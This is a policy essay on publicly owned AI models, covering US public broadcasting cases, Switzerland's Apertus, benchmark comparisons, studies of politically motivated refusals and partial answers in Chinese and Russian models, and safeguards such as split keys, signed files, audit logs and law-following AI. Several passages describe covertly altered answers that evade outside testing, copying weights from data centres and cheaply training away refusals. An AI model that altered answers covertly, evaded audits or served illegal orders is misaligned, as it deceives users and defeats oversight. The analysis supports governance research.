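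The broadcasters won the case but did not get most of their money back. Moss dismissed the claims about the CPB because it no longer existed, and his ruling did not affect Congress's decision. NPR and PBS can again apply for grants from other agencies, but those had provided only a small part of their federal income. NPR's lawyer said that Congress could restore the funding, though it would probably need the president's signature (Neuman, 2026, *Federal judge finds Trump violated free speech by ordering NPR and PBS defunded*). The German court could order an increase in 2021 because it reads Germany's constitution as guaranteeing broadcasters adequate funding, a guarantee the American constitution does not contain.

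The cuts fell largely on programmes Trump had not objected to. CPB grants made up 16% of PBS's budget in 2025, but about 37% of the budget of Lakeland PBS, a northern Minnesota station that makes its region's only local television news programme. A government that wants to punish a national service can therefore do more harm to small partners that depend on the same fund. A public AI programme that paid for both a well-known chatbot and a model for a minority language would have the same weakness.

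Hanretty found little sign that governments used funding to control broadcasters in the countries he studied. He suggested that governments might have preferred to use their power over appointments. The American case supports that explanation. The president did not appoint the managers of NPR or PBS, so funding was the easier way to influence them.

### A private speaker had more protection

Moss's ruling might not protect a state-owned chatbot from political interference. NPR and PBS won because they are private organisations, and the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government. Moss also wrote that the government may fund its own speech and decide which views to convey. If a federal department owned a chatbot, a court would probably treat its answers as government speech, so a president might be able to order it to praise his policies without violating the First Amendment.

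Congress can add protection by statute. Keys (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director* that in November 2026 an appeals court blocked the dismissal of the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, and upheld a law protecting its editorial independence. But Congress can repeal such a law, and many proposals for public AI do not include one.

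A non-profit's model that ran partly on federal grants would be better protected from political interference than a government-owned one. The government could still end the whole grant programme, as it did with the CPB's funding, but it could not single out that model because it disliked the model's answers. This strengthens the case for the government paying others to build public models instead of owning them. State universities would be somewhere in between, since they are public bodies but their researchers have some speech rights.

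### A public model's editorial guidelines

A public chatbot's behaviour specification is a close counterpart to the BBC's editorial guidelines. Suppose a housing minister complains that the chatbot gives unflattering answers about rents. If the specification is published, the managers can show the minister its rule on political questions and test results showing that the chatbot applies the rule to every party. The minister would then have to argue for changing a published rule, which is harder than asking for a more favourable answer.

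A vague rule would not protect the managers in this way. An instruction to be "balanced" could cause the same dispute Danes had over *alsidig*. One party would want the chatbot to present every view about immigration, and another would want views in proportion to their support. Whoever writes the specification would have to choose between these, preferably before an election campaign makes the choice look partisan.

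Any political slant is easier to measure in the chatbot than in a newsroom. Researchers can ask the chatbot the same question a thousand times, changing only the name of the party, which they cannot do with a journalist.

### Private answers

The comparison between public broadcasting and public AI fails because everyone can hear the same broadcast. When news on TVP, Poland's public broadcaster, favoured the president in 2020, rival channels and foreign observers could record it and count the minutes of coverage he received. But each chatbot user sees only their own conversation, and the operator can vary the answers by place, date or account.

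Suppose a minister wants a public chatbot to discourage people from joining protests, but only in some conversations. An outside group tests the chatbot with 10,000 typical user questions. The table shows the group's chance of seeing at least one altered answer.

| Conversations in which the answer changes | Chance that 10,000 test questions reveal it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
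| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Only those of named activists | None, unless an activist takes part |

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the testers will recognise an altered answer. A slightly discouraging reply about a protest looks much like ordinary caution. Testers could improve their chances by asking mostly about protests, but they would first have to suspect that protests were the target.

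A broadcaster also learns little about its audience, whereas a chatbot's operator may hold records of users' questions that a government could use for surveillance. The history of public broadcasting offers no evidence about how well boards and charters would prevent such surveillance.

### Nobody in the newsroom

Hanretty's second explanation, the professionalism of journalists, is even harder to apply to AI. A minister who wants to change the news has to get past editors, reporters and producers, who can argue, stall, leak or resign. At Spain's public broadcaster, journalists formed committees to protest against government interference. In Poland, the new managers had to replace many people, in full public view, before TVP's news became reliably loyal.

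If a model is obedient, the only professionals who could resist are those who write its specification, train it and run it. They are far fewer than the staff of a national broadcaster, and one of them might be able to change the model's standing instructions alone.

Those engineers could adopt professional rules, as Swedish journalists did, and refuse to make changes outside the published specification. But journalists' rules work partly because other journalists notice when someone breaks them. An engineer's unauthorised change to a chatbot would be visible only to people who could compare the live instructions with the published ones. Inspectors could also read a sample of real conversations, but that would expose citizens' private questions to them.

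## What existing national models show

Public bodies in Switzerland, Singapore, Spain and Saudi Arabia have built or adapted their own AI models, so part of the dispute no longer depends on comparisons with broadcasters and power companies. The record of these models helps show whether a public model can be good and popular enough to put pressure on private companies. Critics fear that state power will change what a model tells people. Studies of Chinese and Russian models offer some evidence about this, although private companies own most of the models studied.

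### How Switzerland built Apertus

Few AI models have as full a public record as Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released the first version in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the model's weights). According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), both were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

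The developers used only openly available text. They also removed pages copied in earlier crawls from any website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. They changed the training method so that the model would rarely repeat its sources word for word, and published the code, the data recipes and intermediate versions of the model.

A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter and each token, which for the large model gives:

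6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The developers' own estimate is 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a third below the 10^25 at which the Sanders bill would start to count a model.

The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on a public supercomputer called Alps. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* puts the yearly allowance of the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, at more than 20 million GPU-hours, so the run used at most about 30% of a year's supply. The researchers did not pay a commercial price for that time. Renting the chips would have cost $12–18 million if we assume a price of $2 to $3 an hour, which is only a plausible guess. That excludes salaries, failed attempts and the smaller model. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant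 by design*.

The universities and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 in July 2026. It can take in images and sound, and work through a problem before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team continued training the existing large model on another 2 trillion tokens, about 13% of the original amount.

### A charter written by researchers

Apertus's charter is the closest thing it has to a behaviour specification. Its eleven articles cover subjects such as accuracy, preventing harm and human control. The researchers drew on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism and consensus. They then asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited online and through a university laboratory, whether a chatbot should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, an average of 97.3% agreed.

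This is weak evidence of public consent. Hardly anyone opposes accurate answers or preventing harm, and people disagree mostly about what to do when such principles conflict. Suppose the police ask Apertus to compile a list of protest organisers. Under the charter, Apertus should minimise the collection of personal data and refuse illegal requests, but the police may have a lawful reason for asking. The charter also requires that ultimate control stay "with humans", but doesn't specify which humans. The survey's respondents would probably have disagreed about how Apertus should handle that request.

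The charter affected the first version of Apertus through scores used in its training. The researchers collected questions on controversial subjects and had several AI models write answers, some of them while playing a character based on the charter. Another model then read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The researchers compared each score with the scores of ten answers written by Apertus itself. An answer that scored at least as high as eight of the ten received a reward of 0.8, and training made Apertus more likely to produce answers with high rewards.

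The researchers used Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to do the scoring, except on uncontroversial questions, where they used a model built on Meta's Llama. The Swiss therefore wrote the rules for their public model, but models from private companies abroad scored how well it followed them. The researchers checked Qwen's scoring by having it make good answers progressively worse and then testing whether it ranked them correctly. That test could reveal careless scoring, but it would probably miss a political blind spot, because the same model wrote the bad answers and scored them.

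According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), version 1.5 follows the charter more closely. Xu and colleagues added a separate stage of charter training, but their diagram shows that only the small model went through it. The large model may still have absorbed much of the charter from other stages. Outsiders can ask about this because the developers published the diagram, whereas a ministry that skipped a safety stage in a classified model could keep that secret.

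Outsiders do examine these documents. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave the developers' summary of their training data about 87 out of 100 for transparency as a document, but gave the general information section only about 48 for clarity. For Bovens, accountability also depends on who can impose consequences. The lab can publish a low score and funders can withdraw support, but the charter gives no outside body the power to order a correction.

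### Who can change it

Two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead the project with Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, helps fund it. These people and institutions control the official version, but anyone who accepts the terms of use can download the weights and alter a copy.

Whoever runs a copy of the model also writes its standing instructions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recommend instructions that summarise the charter, but an operator can replace them. Swiss AI's download page for the small model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, says the model comes without an output filter, so an operator who wants one must add it.

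In practice, several organisations share responsibility for a chatbot's answer. Petersen explains in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL neither runs the chatbot nor manages its users' data. If the chatbot gave a harmful answer about a medicine, the fault could lie in EPFL's training or in Current AI's instructions. A user would struggle to find out which, even though every part of Apertus itself is public.

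### Scores and use

Apertus did well among models whose developers publish everything, but poorly against the best models of its size from companies that publish only the weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first version of Apertus and several other national models. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, with one of Meta's models for comparison.

| Model | Who built it | General knowledge | School maths | Harder maths | Cultural knowledge |
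|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities and CSCS | 69.6 | 77.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European universities and companies, with EU funding | 65.3 | 75.5 | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| ALLaM 7B (preview) | The Saudi Data and AI Authority | 62.9 | 58.2 | 15.6 | 55.2 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a Spanish public body | 52.4 | 22.7 | 5.2 | 52.8 |
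| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 94.8 | 60.3 | 69.6 |

The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, so Salamandra and ALLaM are much smaller than the others. Many of the questions are also in English, which does not suit models built for Spanish or Arabic. The comparison between Apertus and Llama is fairer because they are the same size. Llama solved about twice as many of the harder maths problems as Apertus.

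More surprisingly, Llama also beat Apertus on a test of Swiss regional knowledge, scoring 74.3% to Apertus's 67.2%. The Apertus team wrote the test in English and Switzerland's four national languages. A foreign company's model can therefore answer questions about a country more accurately than the country's own model, although that is a different skill from writing good Romansh.

These scores are from 2025, and version 1.5 has improved on nearly every test. Xu and colleagues report that the small model now follows instructions better than every model they compared it with. But the large model remains well behind others of its size in programming, maths and reasoning, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the*. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss firm Artificialy estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.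 This is one practitioner's rough figure, but his firm builds products with Apertus, so he has no obvious reason to underrate it.

Users had downloaded Apertus four million times by its first anniversary, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one engineer may download a model repeatedly and never put it into service. The project's community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino translates government documents with Apertus, which helps its migration office most because the office handles sensitive papers in many languages. Artificialy says it often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city but has not yet used it for a client, mainly because the model's answers too often go beyond the sources it is given.

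Apertus has given at least one government an alternative to commercial translation services, which is part of what Sitaraman and Pascal wanted. It is unlikely to make OpenAI or Google change anything, because its quality is too far behind and many people already use private chatbots for free. Schlag says Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models, so its developers should not be blamed for falling short of them, but advocates can't cite it as proof that a public option would discipline the leading companies.

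Apertus gives more reason to hope that public projects will train future regulators. SATW points out that students in Zurich and Lausanne can work on a modern AI model during their degree, which few students elsewhere can do.

### Public and private budgets

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, about $83 million an hour, they would spend the estimated rental cost of Apertus's main training run every nine to thirteen minutes.

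The comparison exaggerates the difference. Much of the companies' money pays for data centres that will serve customers for years, while the Swiss figure leaves out staff and the cost of building Alps. Comparing machines is more reasonable. Alps has 10,752 AI chips of the kind Apertus used, and other scientists need them too. The proposed European laboratory would have about 200,000 newer chips, but its yearly budget (up to €35 billion over three years) would still be only roughly 2% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

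Money does not explain the whole gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as the large Apertus, but it scored higher on general knowledge and both maths tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute some of their model's weakness in maths and programming to the lack of a kind of training that most of its competitors had received. Version 1.5 adds that training.

Another cause is the decision to use only open data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which runs the SEA-LION project, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, which affects what the model can do. A public body could get a better model by using the undisclosed or disputed data that some companies use, but that model would lose much of what makes Apertus easier to hold to account than a commercial model.

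### Building on someone else's weights

A government can avoid most of the cost by starting with a model that someone else has published. SEA-LION, for example, has adapted Apertus and several other models to Southeast Asian languages.

Suppose a small country wants a good model in its own language and starts from Llama 3.3 70B. Training it further on 200 billion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 operations by the same rule of thumb, a little over 1% of the Apertus run. That would cost around $200,000 at the rental prices assumed above. The country would begin with a model that scores 60% on the harder maths problems instead of 31%, and its engineers could spend their time on the local language.

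The closer the best open-weight models are to the best private ones, the more of the two-year gap this would close. Schneier and Sanders describe free models as only a little behind. If they are right, a public body could stay fairly close to the best private models as long as companies kept publishing new weights.

A public body that used a company's published weights could retrain its copy as it liked, and keep running it even if the company objected or went bankrupt. But it would not control what the model had already learned. Most companies that publish weights do not publish the training data, so the public body could not check which newspapers the data included or which court rulings it left out. Teo says AI Singapore chose Apertus for one version of SEA-LION partly because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model.

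The original company would also decide whether to release a better version for the programme to adapt. A national programme that has spent five years adapting other people's models may have nobody who can train one from scratch. The country could then depend on a foreign company's decisions about what to publish, even though ministers set up the programme to avoid that kind of dependence.

Even Apertus depends on foreign suppliers for its hardware. Switzerland bought the American chips in its Alps supercomputer before the US restricted their export, which SATW calls fortunate. A country that started later might have needed the US government's permission to buy the chips for its own independent model.

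### What a second-rate model can still do

A public model can be useful for surveillance even if it is worse than private models and has few users. A police force that wants to search a million messages only needs a model that reads reasonably well and never refuses.

Bajour, a news site in Basel, has built a tool on Apertus that searches years of public transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Journalists use it to follow a politician's positions over time and find contradictions that would otherwise take days to uncover. This is good journalism, but an interior ministry could use much the same method on activists' posts to find out who organises protests and who has recently become more radical. The method would make mistakes, some of them serious for the people concerned, but that might not deter the ministry.

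Public models could therefore disappoint their supporters and still justify some of their critics' fears. There is no sign that anyone has used Apertus in the way critics fear. A Swiss ministry that wanted to do so could have downloaded a better model from Meta or Alibaba instead of building Apertus.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

A government that controlled a model might also change what the model tells people. The clearest evidence that state power can have this effect comes from China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares Chinese and American models on requests that are identical except for the country they concern. Changing the country to China raised the chance of an outright refusal by about 62 percentage points in the Chinese models and about 23 points in the American ones. Since the American models also refused more often, some of the effect has nothing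 to do with the Chinese government, and the 39-point difference is a better guide to what is peculiar to Chinese models.

The study also varied how likely each request was to help people act together, for example by organising a protest. Refusals of such requests might reflect ordinary caution about public order. To test this, the researchers asked four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three did so, and in 95% of cases they correctly labelled mild political criticism as unlikely to mobilise anyone. Confusion with calls to protest therefore probably doesn't explain why these models refuse to help with mild criticism.

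The fourth model, ByteDance's Doubao, refused even to classify in 85% of requests about political mobilisation in China, but never refused similar requests with no political content.

Counting refusals misses less visible forms of control. When the researchers wrote in Chinese, the models refused outright less often, but more often changed the subject or helped only partly. Such answers made up 23% of replies to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A user who asks for a leaflet criticising a mayor and receives bland advice about civic participation may not realise that anything is missing. Outside testers would struggle to recognise this kind of altered answer in a public chatbot.

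A low overall refusal rate can be misleading too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese political subjects, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals. Chinese political subjects were also the leading category of refusals for one of the study's OpenAI configurations, which emulated ChatGPT, so the subject of a refusal does not by itself prove that a government wanted it.

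Chinese regulation helps explain the pattern. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. A model that met this standard would be helpful on most subjects but refuse to discuss a few, which is roughly how DeepSeek behaves.

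Some of this control is in the weights, not just in a filter on a company's website. *R1dacted* (2025) investigates censorship in copies of DeepSeek's R1 that run on the user's own machine, using 30 ordinary questions on each sensitive subject. A public body that adapts a Chinese open-weight model therefore has to look for refusals that came with it. It can train many of them away once it finds them, but partial answers are the hardest to find.

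Using Qwen, a Chinese model, as a judge carries a smaller risk of the same kind. Qwen used a Swiss charter to score the answers from which Apertus learned to discuss controversial subjects. Nothing suggests that Apertus avoids Chinese politics as a result, but asking it about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan would be an easy test, and more informative than the check the developers describe.

### A state bank's model and its private rival

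Most of the Chinese models in these studies belong to private companies. A hedge-fund manager founded DeepSeek. ByteDance's investors and employees own nearly all of the company, although a state-backed fund has a 1% stake in one of its Chinese subsidiaries and a seat on that subsidiary's board. The studies therefore measure what a state can do to developers it does not own.

Russia offers a rough comparison between state-owned and private models. Sberbank, in which the Russian state holds a narrow majority, makes the model GigaChat. Its main rival is YandexGPT, from the private company Yandex. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked these and other models about political figures in several languages. Both Russian models refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. None of the other models showed such a clear pattern of refusing in its developer's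 main language. DeepSeek and Qwen, for example, refused most often in Arabic.

The study counted some answers as refusals when they only stated that the model had no information about the person. But missing information is a poor explanation for these answers, because a Russian model should have more information about politicians in Russian than in other languages, not less.

The table shows how these models fit together. To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers would have to compare models within a column.

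| | The state can make developers suppress political content | Independent courts limit such orders |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | DeepSeek, Doubao, YandexGPT | GPT, Claude |
| Public or majority-state owner | GigaChat | Apertus |

In the first column, the state bank's model and its private rival behaved alike, which suggests that ownership makes little difference when the government can already tell every developer what to suppress. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one study of two models, but it fits the earlier point that private ownership protects nobody where judges are afraid to rule against the executive.

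The second column matters more for Western proposals, but it has less evidence behind it. These studies do not compare Apertus with private models. Even if Apertus answered political questions freely, the reason might be the Swiss universities' own traditions of independence rather than public ownership in general. ALLaM would be a useful addition to the first column, because a government authority built it in a country that punishes political dissent. We would learn more about state ownership from a careful study of what ALLaM leaves out, in Arabic as well as English, than from another study of DeepSeek.

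### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without owning it or regulating its developer, because models learn from freely available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, describes research from the same year that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the multilingual text developers commonly use for training. When the researchers trained models further on that material, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government.

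The researchers tested this experimentally by changing the training data and observing the result. The experiment does not show how large the effect is in a finished commercial model, where state media are a small part of a huge training set and later training can offset their influence.

Public models may be more exposed to state media than private ones. Apertus's training data excludes websites that opt out of AI crawling. Subscription newspapers have good reason to opt out, while state news agencies that want the widest possible audience have none. A public developer that respects copyright more carefully may therefore get a larger share of its news from governments. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in Apertus, but it could be measured because the data are public.

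The Latvian company Tilde applied extra filters to Russian text on some subjects when it developed TildeOpen, a model for European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on these subjects, so Russian-language pages about them disproportionately repeat the state's position. The paper refers to the Latvian media regulator, which has identified and restricted websites linked to Russian state media.

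They published good reasons for filtering, but filtering gives somebody the power to decide which sources are propaganda, and a government that owned the developer could influence that decision. Latvia's regulator restricted the media of a foreign state that had invaded its neighbour. Another government might add its domestic critics' websites to the list, and the model would then learn little about those critics. Such an omission would be much harder to spot than a refusal, because the model would lack the information rather than visibly withhold it. Publishing the list of excluded sources, as well as the principle behind it, would let those sources object.

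### The test that has not happened

No public frontier model exists, so no government has had the chance to misuse one. The Swiss model Apertus cannot show whether a government would. Switzerland's executive is a council of seven ministers from several parties, who would have to collude to misuse the model. Apertus's developers work at universities, and a government would gain little from controlling it because better models are free.

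The absence of a scandal is also less reassuring for an AI model than for a broadcaster, whose programmes everyone can check. If a ministry had retrained a copy of Apertus to rank activists, the developers in Zurich and Lausanne might never find out. Their download page records an email address and a username, but anyone who has the weights can pass them on.

The managers of Apertus, EuroLLM and Salamandra have not yet come under open pressure from a government's executive branch, as the TVA, the public broadcasters and Anthropic have. How the managers would respond is unknown.

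## Safeguards that would bind a government that owns its model

The TVA's board could decide the future of the Kingston coal plant because there was only one plant to control. An AI model, however, is a file that anyone with access can copy. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

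Many proposals rely on an independent board to oversee the developer, a safeguard that is weaker when another part of the government has its own copy of the model. Suppose the board refuses to let the police use the model to track protesters, but the interior ministry already has a copy, obtained for work it called too secret for the developer's servers. The ministry's engineers retrain that copy and change its instructions. The board still governs the developer and answers to parliament, but it has no power over the ministry's version and may not know that it exists.

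A ministry can also download weights that a private company has published, so controls on a public model matter most when that model is clearly better than the free ones. Controls on officials, and on the data they give a model, matter whichever model they use.

### Dividing the keys to the weights

To make copying harder, Forethought suggests that its proposed international project encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them so that nobody can open them unless two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) agree. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

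The mathematics of splitting a key among several holders is the easy part. If any two holders should be able to recover the key, it can be set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. A threshold of six works the same way, with a more complicated curve that six points determine.

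A single country could give one share each to the developer, the ministry, the audit office, a court and a parliamentary committee, and require any three of the five to release a copy of the model. The ministry would then need two other institutions to agree before it could have a copy. This fails if the head of government chooses the holders of three shares. It can also be too slow, because a government that needs the model during a cyberattack may have to reach a judge in the middle of the night.

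Protecting the model while it runs is harder. In practice a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the building can try to copy them then. Some chips keep the decrypted data inside protected hardware, but researchers with physical access have broken several of these protections. A government that hosts the data centre has the same access, and it has good engineers. Dividing the keys is therefore better at preventing the first illicit copy than at dealing with it afterwards, because a shutdown switch can't disable a copy stored offline.

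Someone could also change the model's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, without touching the weights. To prevent this, the servers could be built to load only files that both the developer and an outside inspector have signed. The inspector could publish a fingerprint of each approved file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. The inspector could then compare fingerprints to check whether a data centre was running the approved version, but only in data centres they could enter.

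### A specification fixed by statute

Parliament could write the behaviour specification into law and require the developer to publish it. A minister who wanted the model to list protest organisers would then have to persuade parliament to change the law or break it, and staff who objected could cite the published specification.

A full specification is too long and changes too often for parliament to vote on every line. Engineers who discover that the model misreads questions about medicines shouldn't need a new law to correct the problem. A workable statute would set a few prohibitions, such as a ban on profiling people by their lawful political activity, and require the developer to publish other changes some weeks before they take effect. An inspector would also have to test whether the model follows the rules.

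Governments will want an exemption for security work, where they have the most reason to want different rules. The statute could let them keep operational details secret but apply the same prohibitions to secret versions of the model. The statute would still offer little protection from a government with a loyal majority, which could repeal it as quickly as Poland's parliament rewrote the law on public television.

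### Logs outside the ministry's control

An auditor who answers to the legislature could hold a record of every official use of the model, including who asked, what they asked for, which databases the model opened and which version of the model they used. Each entry would contain a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so the auditor could detect a deletion. If the auditor receives the entries as officials create them, a minister cannot alter the record after a scandal starts.

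Which requests an auditor reads matters more than how many. Suppose officials send the model a million requests a month, and 50 of them help to build illegal files from tax records. An auditor who reads 1,000 requests at random has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. But if only 5,000 requests opened tax records, including those 50, and the auditor reads 1,000 of these at random, the chance is more than 99.99%.

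Citizens' conversations need different treatment, because a complete record of them would itself be a surveillance tool. The auditor could keep full logs of official use but only version numbers and usage totals for the public service.

In the United States the obvious auditor is the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. It could publish its findings but could not order a department to stop, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. An inspector inside the executive branch could have the power to order a stop but would be easier for the president to dismiss, as President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Neither would get any records from a copy of the model that a department ran on its own machines with logging switched off.

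### Keeping the public service apart from the police

A statute could assign the public chatbot to one government body and any police, intelligence or military models to others, and ban these bodies from sharing weights or conversations. People could then ask the chatbot about a protest or an unpaid tax bill without creating a police record. The police could still have a model, but they would have to buy or build it openly, with a budget the legislature could question.

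American census records had legal protection of this sort before the Second World War. Congress lifted it in 1942, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. An emergency law could remove protection from a chatbot's records in the same way. The best protection is to keep fewer records, because a service that deletes conversations after a few days has few to hand over.

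### Publishing the weights

If a government publishes its model's weights, outsiders can test the model for political slant without permission, and a hospital that dislikes a new version can keep running the old one. Downloaded copies also still work after a government abolishes the institution that made the model, as Congress in effect abolished the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

But publication does not restrict what a ministry does with its private copy, and it removes all control over who else can have one. Engineers can cheaply train a published model to stop refusing requests. If the model turns out to help people attack computer networks or grow a dangerous virus, nobody can recall the weights. These risks are modest for a model like Apertus but serious for a frontier model.

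A public frontier developer could publish only older versions of its model and, as Brundage proposes, let outside researchers study the newest one on its premises. Users could still leave, but only for a weaker model, and a few selected people would inspect the newest one.

### Several public owners

If states, cities and universities each own a model, a president cannot change all of them with one instruction. The US Constitution supports this arrangement because, as the Supreme Court reads it, the federal government cannot order state officials to run federal programmes. Washington could still attach conditions to grants, and a governor might abuse a state's model as readily as a president would a federal one. Few states could afford a frontier model, so most would probably adapt the same open weights and end up with the same faults.

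Having several owners protects users better than it protects people under surveillance. Someone whose public chatbot avoids a political subject can switch to another state's, as long as at least one owner is honest. But a government that wants files on its opponents can get them through any owner that complies, even if all the others refuse. To prevent that, the owners would have to share the keys to a single model, so that several of them had to approve each new use.

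### Votes and money

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to run an AGI project under the US government's direct control. She wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or widening its permissions. Engineers could object through a channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, and a representative would speak for them so they could stay anonymous. Staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Her main concern is catastrophic risk, but the same procedures would help people object to an improper order.

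A supermajority rule adds less protection than it appears to because, after *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss board members at will. If a seven-member board needs five votes instead of four to approve a new police use, a president with three allies has to replace two members instead of one. The rule would help more if the government filled only a third of the seats, as on German broadcasting councils. It would also help to make stopping a use easier than starting one, for instance by requiring five votes to permit a new use but letting any two members suspend one until the board meets.

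The statute also has to cover periods when the board lacks a quorum. When the TVA's board lacked one, its managers carried on under existing policies, and a public AI developer could likewise keep the last approved version of its model in service. But nobody should be able to release copies of the model or permit new uses until the board has a quorum again. Otherwise, a president could empty the board and leave those decisions to a ministry.

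A board that refuses an order may lose its budget. Congress cancelled the broadcasters' funding after approving it two years ahead, so an endowment would be safer. At a 4% annual payout, a university programme that spends $100 million a year would need an endowment of $2.5 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would spend €10–12 billion a year and need €250–300 billion, which no government is likely to provide at once. An endowment would also make a bad board harder to correct, so the legislature would need to keep its powers to investigate the developer and remove directors for misconduct.

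### Constitutional and information duties

An American government cannot avoid constitutional limits by setting up a corporation. Michael Lebron signed a contract to put a political display on a billboard at New York's Penn Station. A vice president of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, rejected the display under a policy against political advertising there, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (Amtrak)*.

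In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court of the United States held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law, to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The Court rejected Amtrak's argument that it was not part of the government because the law that created it said it wasn't.

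A public AI corporation would normally meet this test. If it closed the accounts of people who criticised the president, they could sue. Constitutional limits on searches would also apply to how it handled their conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not meet the test under the Sanders bill, even if the government held half their shares, because no special law created them.

Under the test, the government's lasting power to choose the directors is part of what binds the corporation to the Constitution, but the same power lets a president change the corporation's policies. A foundation that chose its own directors could better resist a president, but its users would probably have no First Amendment claim against it.

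*Lebron* also gives users little control over what the chatbot says, because a court would probably treat its answers as government speech, which is allowed to take sides. *Covert Coercion* (Schiller, 2025) warns that a government can also use the government-speech doctrine to defend itself when it pressures private speakers into silence. If the chatbot told millions of users not to trust a newspaper, the government could say it was only expressing its opinion.

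Whether a model's output is speech remains unsettled. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that it is not, because models lack intentions, and that users therefore have no free-speech right to receive it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues the opposite. A federal district court declined to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide despite the argument that the First Amendment protected a chatbot's words, but the case settled before a higher court could rule. If Atkinson and colleagues are right, a government might lose the doctrine's protection for its chatbot's answers, but users would still have no right to balanced answers.

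Freedom-of-information duties depend more on Congress. Under *Lebron*, Congress's label for a corporation settles whether statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act apply to it. The federal Freedom of Information Act normally covers government corporations, but Congress could exempt an AI developer. Without an exemption, a journalist could request old versions of the specification or the board's emails with the White House. The act exempts classified information, some police records and internal advice, so requests would reveal more about a biased chatbot than about a secret police model.

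### A model that refuses illegal orders

The safeguards described so far restrain the people who control a model. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes restraining the model too. The paper defines AI agents as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should serve their controllers only within the law and refuse illegal orders. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this helps its controller and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

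A law-following model answers more to the law and less to its owner. It would replace some of the refusals by officials that are lost when AI takes over their work. Its refusals would also have a better claim to legitimacy than refusals based on a company's private rules, because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about them.

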